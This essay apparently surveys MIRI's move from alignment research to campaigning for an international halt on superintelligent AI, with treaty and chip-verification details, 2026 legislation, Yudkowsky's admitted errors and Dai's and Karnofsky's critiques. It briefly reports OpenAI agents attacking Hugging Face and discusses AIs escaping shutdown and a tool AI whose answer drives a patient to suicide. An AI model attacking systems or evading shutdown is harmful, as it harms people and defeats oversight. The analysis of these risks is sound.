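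Wei Dai had recommended something similar in 2004. The plan would probably be slow, since selecting embryos for intelligence takes generations. Readers who discussed MIRI's strategy online disagreed about whether gene editing could do it sooner. Emulating a brain would take far better scanning than is possible now. A halt that lasts decades has to survive many changes of government. Unless the agreement also stops computers and algorithms from improving, breaking it will take fewer and fewer chips.

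As a fallback in case governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided they had to. Officials would need to know where AI chips are and who is using them for what. They would also need the legal power to order people to stop, and some arrangement with other countries so that no country has to stop alone.

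This is easier for politicians to support than a halt, because they only have to believe that they might one day want to stop AI, not that it is about to kill everyone. MIRI also thought that a serious AI disaster, short of extinction, might frighten governments into acting. Unprepared governments would then have to work out how to find the chips during the emergency.

An off switch won't help, though, if humanity can't recover from the first disaster. Someone must also be willing to use it, and a government that has just been told its country is winning the AI race may not be.

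### Objections to the strategy

MIRI included one objection in a footnote to the announcement, attributed only to "Lisa", evidently Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme. She agreed that pushing for regulation could help in the short term, but thought that MIRI's real advantage was in research and that it should hire more people to do experiments.

Thiergart wanted research that regulators could use. If a law required an AI to pass a safety test, for example, someone would have to work out what to measure and whether the measurement meant anything. She thought government scientists and AI companies lacked strong technical arguments, and that MIRI was better placed to supply these, preferably based on experiments, than to make philosophical arguments to the public. She also thought that influencing the companies and building an academic consensus was more promising than hoping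 for substantial regulation within one to three years. Nearly three years later, no government has imposed anything like a halt.

A reader of MIRI's announcement thought it was much too soon to give up on alignment. By this reader's count, only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, and many of them started from similar assumptions. If alignment researchers are making a shared mistake, their slow progress is little evidence of how hard the problem is for someone who doesn't make it. Physicists of the late nineteenth century, for example, spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Physics moved quickly once Einstein dropped that idea.

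Breakthroughs of this kind come suddenly, but nobody can ensure that one comes before AGI. The argument is a good reason for more people to try new approaches, but a weaker reason to rely on them.

Dai had a different worry. If MIRI tells everybody that alignment is very hard, and AI companies then seem to make progress on it over the next few years, MIRI and its allies could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to their other reasons for slowing down. This could happen whether the progress is real or an illusion that outsiders can't see through.

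Dai also thought the case for a pause could stand on much weaker claims. He put the chance of doom from a failure of alignment at about 50%, and the chance of doom even if alignment succeeded at about 50% too. (By doom he meant losing most of the future's potential value, which includes more than extinction.) Together these give

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

or a 75% chance of doom. He considered that more than enough to justify something like a pause, without anyone having to be nearly certain that alignment will fail.

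A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI should say what it believes and lose credibility if its predictions turn out wrong. The staff member was also wary of warning governments that bad people might misuse AI, because a government might then decide to build the AI first to keep it in good hands. And if people could safely use AI for something like building nanotechnology, the staff member would rather use it to stop anyone else from destroying the world, which is more or less MIRI's 2017 plan. So for at least some people at MIRI, the preference for a halt depends heavily on alignment being out of reach, and Dai's weaker argument would not have been enough to change their strategy.

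Some readers thought MIRI had done harm simply by announcing its pessimism, since this might discourage young people who would otherwise have worked on alignment. That is a real harm if MIRI is wrong about the technical problem, but if it is right, those people are better off knowing.

### A different organisation

Bourgon took over from Soares on a trial basis in February 2023. MIRI made the change official in June and announced it in October. The change partly recognised how the two already divided the work, but it also gave Bourgon much more authority over MIRI's direction.

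In early 2024, MIRI started a technical governance team with two members, Thiergart and the researcher Peter Barnett, and hoped to expand it to five to eight people by the end of the year. The team would look for weaknesses in AI companies' safety policies, work on better standards, and answer requests for comment from bodies such as the EU and the UN. This work was close to what Thiergart had asked for in her footnote.

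The communications staff had a more direct job, which MIRI described that May as convincing the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide. MIRI observed that policymakers mostly seek compromises, which is awkward because it believes that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown will prevent disaster. American law also limits how much of its budget a charity like MIRI can spend on lobbying, so it works with other groups that are freer to lobby.

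MIRI had less and less room for its old research. In January 2024 its agent foundations team was the same size as before, though MIRI had not tried to expand it. By the summer MIRI was dropping the team. An outsider who commented on MIRI's June newsletter (MIRI, 2024) had at first thought this such a bad move that they drafted an open letter against it, because they wanted the theory to be ready in case AIs could one day help finish it. After talking to the researchers, the commenter decided that the team would be healthier in its own organisation, where it could raise money and set its own agenda, than in one that had no hope for its work. The commenter was helping to set up such an organisation.

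MIRI could afford to change direction because of its earlier donors. It had received large gifts in 2020 and 2021, most of them when it was still an alignment research organisation, so it did not need to run a fundraiser for six years. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years. But it did not know whether the donors who had funded its technical research would also fund its efforts to persuade governments and the public.

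MIRI expected to have spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and to have $10 million left at the end of the year. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, so it was $6 million short of the two years of reserves it likes to keep. It asked donors for $4.4 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million. The largest share of the planned spending, $3.2 million, was for outreach. Most of the $2.3 million for research was for governance, and MIRI now supported only a small amount of alignment research.

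One potential donor asked what MIRI had produced in recent years and what each project had cost. Duncan Sabien, a staff member, answered that MIRI wanted the freedom to try odd things that each had a small chance of working, and that donors who preferred a specific, measurable product should probably give elsewhere. Sabien's personal view was that agent foundations and the 2025 book were clear successes, and that the private research push had been the right bet but had resulted in "(essentially) nothing".

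This answer is honest, but donors still have to rely largely on MIRI's own judgement of its work, as they did when its research was secret, although they can now read the book.

### The book and the draft agreement

MIRI made the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the centre of a campaign. It spent far more producing and promoting the book than it earned from it, and did not expect to make money. It collected endorsements from people who agree on little else, including Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and from a retired three-star general and the economist Ben Bernanke. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, and millions of people watched interviews with Yudkowsky or Soares.

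Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. According to *MIRI Newsletter #125*, Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a hearing in January 2026, and Yudkowsky and Soares briefed Senator Bernie Sanders on the danger of superintelligence. MIRI thought it was too early to be confident about the book's effect.

MIRI had noticed that people took the problem more seriously when they heard about it from someone they already trusted, so for 2026 it planned to produce less new material and help other people explain the danger to their own audiences. It still appeared in public. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and listed a talk by Soares at Harvard that spread widely on TikTok. A survey before and after the talk suggested that it had changed some minds, but people who go to a talk on whether AI will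 kill everyone may be easier to persuade than most.

Meanwhile, the governance team was working out what governments should sign. MIRI posted a tentative treaty on the book's website when the book came out, and the team followed it in November 2025 with a fuller proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, calls for stopping dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using the safe systems they already have. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check that everyone was complying.

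A rough calculation shows why chips are a good thing to watch. Suppose that an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and that inspectors ignore anyone with no more than 16 chips. A powerful AI chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them running flat out would reach the limit in

10^24 / (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds

or about two years. Inspectors can therefore leave small users alone and concentrate on large data centres, which are hard to hide.

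But an agreement that restricts only chips will slowly stop working as algorithms improve. If somebody finds a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the same 16 chips can do it in about ten weeks. The agreement therefore has to restrict some research as well. That is probably the hardest part of the proposal to enforce, because inspectors can count chips in a building but can't easily tell what a researcher is thinking about, and it gets harder the longer the halt lasts.

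MIRI admitted that it had only begun working on the details. It still wanted to know what governments could do right away with a little political will or with a lot, and exactly which laws would make companies use chips that report their own activity. In late 2025, Bourgon testified to a Canadian House of Commons committee, and MIRI's Aaron Scher spoke about verification to the UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board.

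### Can governments be moved?

Much of the public was probably on MIRI's side before the book. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a campaign group's defence of its protests, cites a September 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 63% of Americans said that regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI. Respondents gave up nothing by saying this, so the figure doesn't show how many would still agree if a ban meant losing money or a better medical treatment.

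In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Over 32,000 people had signed by the time the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*.

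Mowshowitz pointed out that the statement's loudest opponents mostly didn't expect superintelligence within the next few years. He argued that if they were right, a sensible version of the ban would hardly affect anyone for years, so they had little reason to object. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because AI is advancing so quickly that a ban might soon have to stop something companies are about to do.

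American politicians began to propose laws of this kind in 2026. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data* lists the warnings the bill cites, which come from heads of AI companies, Hinton and Bengio, and the Future of Life Institute's statements. MIRI is not on the list, which suggests it was one influence among several.

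*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, also quotes two people building AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

If they meant it, their situation is easier than a prisoner's dilemma, because each would rather stop as long as everyone else stops. They lack a way to be sure that the others will stop, which a treaty with good inspections could provide. But they may not have meant it, since it is easy to promise to stop on a condition you don't expect to be met.

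Events did more than any campaign to bring the subject into the open that summer and autumn. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the leading companies were racing irresponsibly towards AI that improves itself. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) records that the head of Anthropic's alignment work shared some of his concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning such systems. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #185* that people had already begun to admit they thought AI might kill everyone, and that Coxon's resignation prompted a great many more to do so.

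This is close to what MIRI had hoped for in 2024, when it wrote that early policy work might prove useful after a disaster that people survived. Legislators had proposals ready, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain.

The American bill came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, the United States would also have to seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

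That is very close to what MIRI has asked for, but MIRI wants the ban to end one day, and the bill also covers less capable systems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligent if it matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. MIRI would call such a system AGI, and a strict court might decide that some existing systems already qualify.

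Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill. One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. But the bill is unlikely to pass, because Republicans control Congress and have struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

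The UN General Assembly met the same week. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control, and the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the speeches on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said governments now had to take practical steps, including halting work on AI that improves itself.

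Trump's position matters more than all the other speeches combined, because MIRI's draft agreement can't work without the United States. He may still change it. Within days, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI. The two countries could hardly agree to stop without such a dialogue, though it could go on for years without producing an agreement.

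The Center for AI Safety also reported that six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House that September. The accord concerns safety teams and audits, and doesn't require anyone to stop or slow down. Auditors may learn things a government would need to know before it could shut a project down, which is a small part of what MIRI means by an off switch. Most of the other parts, including the legal power to shut a project down, are still missing.

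Governments have changed what they say about AI a great deal since 2023, but their actions have changed much less. MIRI was right that they would listen. They have done less of what it hoped, though it never said that they were likely to act.

MIRI has kept to its strategy. Its newest posts include a statement by Scher, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf. In it, Scher notes that people in policy have only recently learned of the danger of extinction. In October 2026 MIRI updated a memo for policymakers that collects Chinese statements since 2017 in favour of international cooperation on AI. The memo is evidently meant to answer the objection that China would never agree to a halt.

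Another memo deals with the idea that a company or government could simply shut down an AI that went out of control. MIRI expects AI agents will soon be able to support themselves and operate without people. If that happens, an off switch will work only if governments have built and used it beforehand.

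## Which of its premises did MIRI itself say had broken?

In strategy updates, debates and interviews over twenty years, MIRI and its leaders have withdrawn at least seven beliefs that its plans once depended on.

Some of MIRI's beliefs turned out to be false. Others were reasonable when MIRI adopted them, but then the world changed. MIRI gave up on the rest because it no longer saw time to act on them, so those may still have been true.

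| What MIRI believed | Who withdrew it, and when | In what words | How it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more intelligent mind will also be more moral | Yudkowsky, by about 2003 | Wrong about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences | Found false |
| More computing power alone won't take AI very far | Yudkowsky, most fully in 2021 | "I sure shifted a lot" | Found false |
| AGI is far enough off for slow mathematics | MIRI, gradually from 2017 | The field "is working under a deadline" (2020) | Overtaken by events |
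| A small team can find a replacement for gradient descent in time | Soares in 2020, for himself and Yudkowsky | "Largely failed" | Abandoned, partly for lack of time |
| Aligned AI is the likeliest way to stop others from building dangerous AI | MIRI, January 2024 | Had "much more hope" in this "until recently" | Abandoned, largely for lack of time |
| Outreach is not MIRI's job | MIRI, in 2023 | Policy and communications are "a higher priority" than research | Overtaken by events |
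| The public and governments will not listen | Yudkowsky and MIRI, in 2023 | "Maybe I assumed incorrectly" | Found partly false |

The beliefs about mathematics, gradient descent and aligned AI all depended on how fast alignment research could progress compared with AI itself, so MIRI hardly made three separate discoveries in revising them. Much of what changed was its estimate of how much time was left.

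Yudkowsky had explained in 2021 why MIRI relied on aligned AI. He argued that the first people to build AGI would have to use it to prevent the world's destruction. If people could prevent it without a superintelligence, they could just do so, but *Practically a Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes his conclusion that "no such human-doable act apparently exists". He also thought that politicians would not consider any policy powerful enough.

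An enforced international halt would be an act of this kind, and people could carry it out without a superintelligence. MIRI thought both the halt and building aligned AGI first were unlikely to succeed, but it came to favor the halt when the range of acceptable policies seemed to widen in 2023.

### Outreach

In MIRI's 2018 strategy update, Soares wrote that when MIRI says it is doing alignment research, "we really genuinely don't mean outreach." MIRI only wanted to make progress on the problem, not to build up the field or persuade machine-learning researchers to take safety more seriously.

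Soares agreed that well-aimed outreach could be very valuable. But he thought that it already made up a large majority of the work people did because they were worried about AGI, and that MIRI was better at research. (He counted people who chose technical problems mainly to draw others into the field.)

Soares also thought a small group did more good by getting its concepts straight than by trying to influence everyone else. In 1998, he argued, even people who are now serious thinkers about AI risk said confused things about it, and good scientists could tell, so preaching to those scientists would have achieved little. Once a few people had cleared up enough of the confusion, Nick Bostrom could set out the argument about AI risk in a book, and it began to reach researchers.

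MIRI partly reversed this position five years later. In 2018, Soares was mostly talking about influencing other researchers, whereas MIRI's new audience was politicians and the public. The change is also consistent with his theory, since the case that AI is dangerous can be clear enough to spread long before anyone knows how to make AI safe. The claim about MIRI's own strengths held up less well. By 2023 MIRI's main research project had failed, and Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* had almost certainly reached more people than all of MIRI's papers.

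Yudkowsky had also doubted that public alarm would do any good. In September 2021, a guest at his online discussion pointed out that public hostility had slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that the public had rejected even the good uses and driven the science into other countries. He called public fear "a big powerful uncontrollable thing that doesn't move in the smart direction".

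The day after the *TIME* article appeared, he told an interviewer why he had written it. He had assumed that a halt had no popular support, but his friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to the idea, so it seemed foolish to him not to say what ought to happen. He withdrew that assumption, but not his warning that frightened people may demand the wrong thing.

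He hasn't clearly become more hopeful about governments either. In the 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, he doubted that the United States and China would cooperate deeply on AI before it had caused any disasters, because nothing like that had ever happened. MIRI's draft agreement depends on such cooperation between the two countries.

### What Yudkowsky says he got wrong about deep learning

In "Magical Categories" (2008), Yudkowsky asked why nobody made a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves until it could produce winning ones. He wrote that people in the 1950s had thought AI might be that simple, but that it wasn't. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess in roughly this way, using games it played against itself.

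An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero, became superhuman at Go after three days of playing itself, without studying any human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted this as evidence for his side of an old argument with Robin Hanson. Hanson had thought an AI would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge, and specialised parts from many companies. DeepMind discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go and ended up with a simpler program that played better.

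Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". He thought he had been too moderate, and that "reality held a more extreme position than I did". Most of his case for sudden progress had been about AIs that improve themselves, but Go programs had made their leap without improving their own design.

In a 2021 debate, Ngo asked Yudkowsky how much Paul Christiano's arguments for gradual progress had changed his mind. Yudkowsky said he didn't remember them changing it at all, but he had "shifted a lot over events like Alpha Zero and the entire deep learning revolution".

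Yudkowsky said his mistake was close to one he calls the Law of Earlier Failure, in which people imagine a plan failing at its most interesting stage when it usually fails earlier, for some boring reason. For example, a company's founders may worry about how their app will handle a million users, and then fail to hire enough programmers to write it. In his argument with Hanson, he missed the boring possibility that someone could make real progress on a problem by applying 10,000 of Google's AI chips to it.

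Ngo thought this sounded more like an early success. Yudkowsky answered that it was an early failure of Hanson's arguments. He said his own argument about self-improvement had been correct but about the wrong subject, and that this teaches a different lesson from a wrong argument about the right subject. Ngo replied that anyone who forecasts with such an argument also assumes that nothing else will make it irrelevant, and that the forecast is false if that assumption is. Yudkowsky accepted this and said he had learned to state such assumptions explicitly.

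He traced all of this to what he called his "ur-failure", which was letting himself be influenced by an audience that had been nodding along very seriously to Hanson. He thought about how Hanson might be right and how to persuade the audience, but too little about whether the truth might be even further from Hanson's view than his own was. He added that if he was wrong about other things, he might well be wrong in similar ways.

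This confession is frank but rather comfortable, because it mostly amounts to not having been extreme enough. One reader objected that deep learning had contradicted Yudkowsky and Hanson in different ways and shouldn't be placed on a scale between their views.

In an online comment, Yudkowsky wrote that it had been "very unpleasantly surprising" how little design it took to make systems that generalise, and how fast they improved with more computing power. But he acknowledged that if AI can get that far without improving itself, it might also spend some time at an interesting level short of superintelligence before self-improvement takes off. He wasn't sure that this would help, though Christiano's hopes depend on such a period.

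Language models surprised Yudkowsky again. He told Ngo that OpenAI's GPT-3 was some evidence for Dario Amodei's views, which seemed to him close to Christiano's. He gave Amodei credit for predicting that bigger networks would keep improving, and Demis Hassabis for predicting that deep learning would work at all. In a 2023 interview, he said that GPT-4 had gone further than he expected this approach to go, and that one should say "oops" when that happens.

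These admissions also bear on MIRI's original plan, which depended on insight mattering more than computing power. Yudkowsky doesn't make that connection in any of these remarks.

Clara Collier, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for *Asterisk* magazine, thought Yudkowsky had learned too little from the surprise. The technology had changed completely since 2008, she wrote, "yet nothing about the core MIRI story has changed". A critic quoted this under MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal and added that, as late as about 2016, Yudkowsky had expected AGI to come from symbolic AI, in which programmers write out the rules. The critic later checked the old conversations and marked this recollection as unreliable. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that traditional symbolic systems would not become generally intelligent "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon".

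Duncan Sabien of MIRI, speaking only for himself, replied that the choice between deep learning and symbolic AI "was never a crux". As he understands Yudkowsky's view, any AI powerful enough to end all wars or take people to the stars will be very hard to make safe, even if people build it from parts they thoroughly understand. Training a neural network gives them less understanding than that.

Another commenter answered that Sabien was defending a milder claim than the book's. Someone can believe a superintelligence would be hard to make safe without believing it would kill everyone. To get from the first belief to the second, they need to know something about how real AIs work.

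The commenter has a point. Collier had suggested, for example, that AIs trained on human writing might pick up human values. Yudkowsky argued against this idea in 2023, saying that an actor who plays a vampire slayer does not become one. Similarly, he argued, an AI that learns to predict everybody on the internet has learned to play any of them, but its own wants could be quite alien. He allowed that human text might make a good result ten times as likely, but he thought the chance would still be almost zero. Whether he is right depends on what happens inside these particular systems.

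MIRI's own search for a replacement for gradient descent also makes it hard to treat the method as a side issue.

### What MIRI has kept

Four of MIRI's main beliefs have survived all these changes:

- Alignment is very hard. Yudkowsky has become more pessimistic about this, and no longer believes that civilisation as it stands would solve the problem with 30 to 50 years of hard work.
- The first superintelligence decides what happens to everybody. *Did the Alignment Community Underestimate Its Power* quotes his 2008 name for this, the "first-mover effect in superintelligence". In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".
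- Current methods are inadequate. MIRI said in December 2025 that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques".
- Humanity should build superintelligence eventually. In a footnote to the 2018 update, Soares wrote that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping everyone out.

When Soares calls the situation nearly hopeless, he means something different from Yudkowsky. He thinks alignment is roughly as hard as other sciences that people have mastered, and has said it is "flatly false" that he considers it extraordinarily difficult as a purely technical problem. He is pessimistic because people probably have to master alignment before they have had much time to work with general AIs, and because he sees almost nobody working on the hard parts.

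MIRI's belief about the first superintelligence used to be its reason to hurry. MIRI now doubts that anyone can make one safe in time, so the same belief has become a reason to stop everyone from building one.

### Smarter people first

If superintelligence is worth having but people today aren't able to align it, someone more capable has to. Soares and Yudkowsky therefore think humanity should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

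Besides worrying that today's researchers are too slow, Yudkowsky thinks that society, and academic bureaucracy in particular, can't tell real alignment work from bogus work. If he's right, more money and time could produce a large field full of plausible mistakes, and no one in charge would notice.

Wei Dai argued that if society can't judge alignment research, politicians also can't tell that Yudkowsky is right about how hard alignment is. A MIRI staff member replied that politicians don't have to judge that, because they can much more easily find out that the problem is unsolved, that experts disagree about how to solve it, and that many leaders in the field see a serious chance of failure.

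Yudkowsky thinks enhancement is safer than building an AI because it starts with minds very similar to ours, many of which are already kind. He doesn't think it is completely safe. Animal breeders who select for one trait usually change others too, and people bred to be kinder than anyone has ever been might turn out strange in ways nobody expected.

In 2023 he called the options "Hail Mary passes", meaning last-ditch attempts that were unlikely to succeed. He doubted there was time for genetic engineering. Brain scanners might show people when they are rationalising, so that they can learn to stop. Someone might also scan a brain in fine detail, run it as a computer program and then improve it. If he could dictate the laws, he would ban large training runs except for AI that works only on biology and has not learned from text on the internet.

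This is less of a reversal than it looks. In 2008 he wrote that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing people, and that he might "switch jobs" if he learned of a better technique. Since then he seems to have become much more pessimistic about AI, rather than more optimistic about enhancement.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the main case against enhancement in the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He thinks the world's existing geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than to make AI safe, and that more geniuses would speed up both kinds of work and bring the disaster sooner. Even if parents could choose their children's personalities, he sees no reason to expect them to choose the kind of person who worries about human extinction.

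His objection is strongest if AI companies are free to hire the new geniuses. Under an enforced halt, the geniuses could study alignment while the law kept everyone from building the dangerous systems. So enhancement depends on the halt working and lasting long enough for the children to grow up.

Scanned brains would not need to grow up, but whoever owned the computer would have complete power over the person running on it. Even a well-meaning person who became superhumanly intelligent, and lived through a million years of thought in one of our years, might destroy the world by accident. Some readers suggested enhancing many people slowly and together, so that none could get far ahead of the others.

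### What MIRI has never taken back

MIRI's critics think some of its other premises have failed too, although MIRI hasn't disowned them. The most serious of these is the belief that a small group may rightly decide for the whole world. Dai argued in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that a team relying on speed and secrecy could not also consult everyone else fairly. He would have been more willing to excuse MIRI if it had said at the time that ideally nobody should build AGI, but he couldn't remember it saying so before it changed strategy.

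MIRI now wants governments to make the decision together, so it no longer needs this belief. But it gave up the old plan because it thought the plan would fail, and in 2024 at least one member of its staff still said that people who had a controllable AI should use it to stop everyone else. Oliver Habryka doubts that MIRI ever meant to make such a decision itself.

Critics also object to MIRI's confidence that a few people could settle the philosophy. Dai complained that Yudkowsky claimed to have solved metaethics (what moral statements mean and what could make them true) and was willing to tackle all the philosophical problems of Friendly AI by himself. A comment on *What Just Happened*, a retrospective on the alignment field, says the plan was for a small team with "potentially just 1 philosopher". Dai had asked Yudkowsky at the time how the others on such a team would catch his mistakes.

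Finally, Dai doubted that any single act could have ended the danger. He argued that if an AI burned all the world's GPUs, everyone would start building new ones the next day, and he thought the act Yudkowsky really had in mind had similar problems. MIRI's draft agreement doesn't depend on one act being enough, because governments would keep inspecting and enforcing for as long as the halt lasts. MIRI has not said that the earlier idea of a single act was a mistake.

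## Was the plan a mistake from the start?

MIRI gave up on building aligned AI first because it came to believe that nobody could solve alignment in time. It couldn't have been sure of that in 2004, or even in 2013, so a defender can say the plan was worth trying in case alignment turned out to be easy. Wei Dai argues in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that the plan was bad even if alignment was easy, and that people had enough reason to see this at the time.

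### What Dai said then

Dai had been recommending warnings and human enhancement to MIRI since 2004, so he isn't relying on hindsight. He credited Vinge and the researcher Carl Shulman, who discussed "iterated embryo selection" in 2009, and didn't claim to have invented the alternative himself.

Dai's main reason for distrusting the plan came from cryptography. He was afraid researchers would prove an AI design safe and then discover a mistake in the proof, or in the definition of "safe" that it used. Cryptographers still make both kinds of mistake after decades of work on security proofs. Dai thought proving an AI Friendly would be considerably harder, and that nobody would have decades to improve the methods.

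In 2013 Dai asked why MIRI so seldom answered criticism of its strategy. Luke Muehlhauser replied that answering takes an enormous amount of time, and gave the example of Nick Bostrom, who was spending about two and a half years on a book that would cover perhaps 10% of the basics. Dai thought this was a reasonable excuse for ignoring people who didn't know the subject, but not for ignoring him, since he accepted most of MIRI's assumptions and disputed only one or two points at a time. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky then replied to some of his posts.

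Dai also worried that MIRI's mathematics would bring AGI sooner. Another commenter doubted this, because the work on self-reference seemed more useful for keeping an AI's goals stable than for making it intelligent. The commenter was probably right, since that work has contributed very little to today's leading systems.

Dai didn't trust his own judgement much either. In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, he wrote that he couldn't trust any critics of Friendly AI, himself included, and that Yudkowsky's side didn't seem much better at working out what to do. He had once been keen on the cypherpunks, who hoped to protect people's freedom with cryptography, but he lost faith in their ideas after inventing some of the key technology and seeing how it would have to work.

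### Karnofsky's objections

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell approached the question as an adviser to donors. He had already written on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't think MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was a good place to give money. Karnofsky (2012) explained why at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

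Karnofsky imagined that MIRI had built a vastly superhuman AI and had what it believed was an airtight argument that the AI's goals were Friendly. He also imagined that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. Even then, he put the chance of a disaster at more than 90% if MIRI switched the AI on. The goals might not be the ones the programmers had in mind, or the programmers might have chosen catastrophic goals. The AI might also have a flaw in its model of the world that would appear only after it had changed its surroundings a great deal. He thought complex plans usually fail when people can't try them out and correct them.

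Karnofsky's second objection was that MIRI had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool, and his third was that its theory would probably turn out to be irrelevant. He had pressed the third point a year earlier in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a MIRI supporter (GiveWell, 2011). Tallinn wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it began to behave strangely, but admitted that nobody could yet say how useful they would be. Karnofsky compared some of MIRI's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

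He concluded that if MIRI's theory affected the risk of extinction at all, it would increase the risk, but he thought it far more likely that the theory would have no effect.

He had doubts about the organisation too. It had won few impressive endorsements, and its best-known supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, didn't seem to share its views. Its staff appeared to think they were unusually rational, but Karnofsky saw no achievements to show it. They spent most of their time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. In 2009 somebody had stolen $118,803 from MIRI, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

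Muehlhauser largely accepted this part. After reading a draft, he said that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken but never clearly answered by MIRI in writing. He reported that MIRI had won court judgments against two former employees for the theft and that at least three staff members now checked the accounts. He said MIRI had done so little research because a proper team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and MIRI had still been trying to attract both.

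Yudkowsky disputed the 90% figure. He asked how anyone could be so sure in advance that all those intelligent people would miss something. He argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and that the number of traps is limited. He said he would be pretty relaxed if humanity had 200 years to solve the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong.

But as Karnofsky argued, guessing wrong carries a penalty. Yudkowsky was right that the 90% figure had little support, though the reason for it was sound. Ten years later, he made much the same reason central to "AGI Ruin", where he argued that people have to get alignment right on the first attempt that matters.

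### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. He described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in the second of two steps:

1. Work out which action A would do most to increase some quantity P, according to the data D.
2. A tool then shows people A and its likely consequences. An agent does A.

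If programmers can separate the steps, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky thought such a program would have no reason to deceive anyone, since it would not be trying to bring anything about. People could use it to study the dangers of agents, and it might help so much that it made all earlier work on Friendliness obsolete.

Yudkowsky replied that this sounds safe only when described in English. A tool can't examine every possible plan, so it needs a clever way to search for good ones, and the user gets whatever that search tends to find. It also has to choose how to explain a plan that may be too complicated for anyone to check. Programming it to score explanations by accuracy can still go wrong. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool reports that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient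 despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

He also denied that tools were the obvious answer to the problem of AI. Many eminent people had proposed answers they thought obvious, and hardly any had proposed this one. Most software already acts without human approval, such as the programs that adjust a car's fuel mixture or trade in microseconds. He thought people would need MIRI's kind of specialist to judge whether a tool was safe, whichever design they chose.

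Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world.

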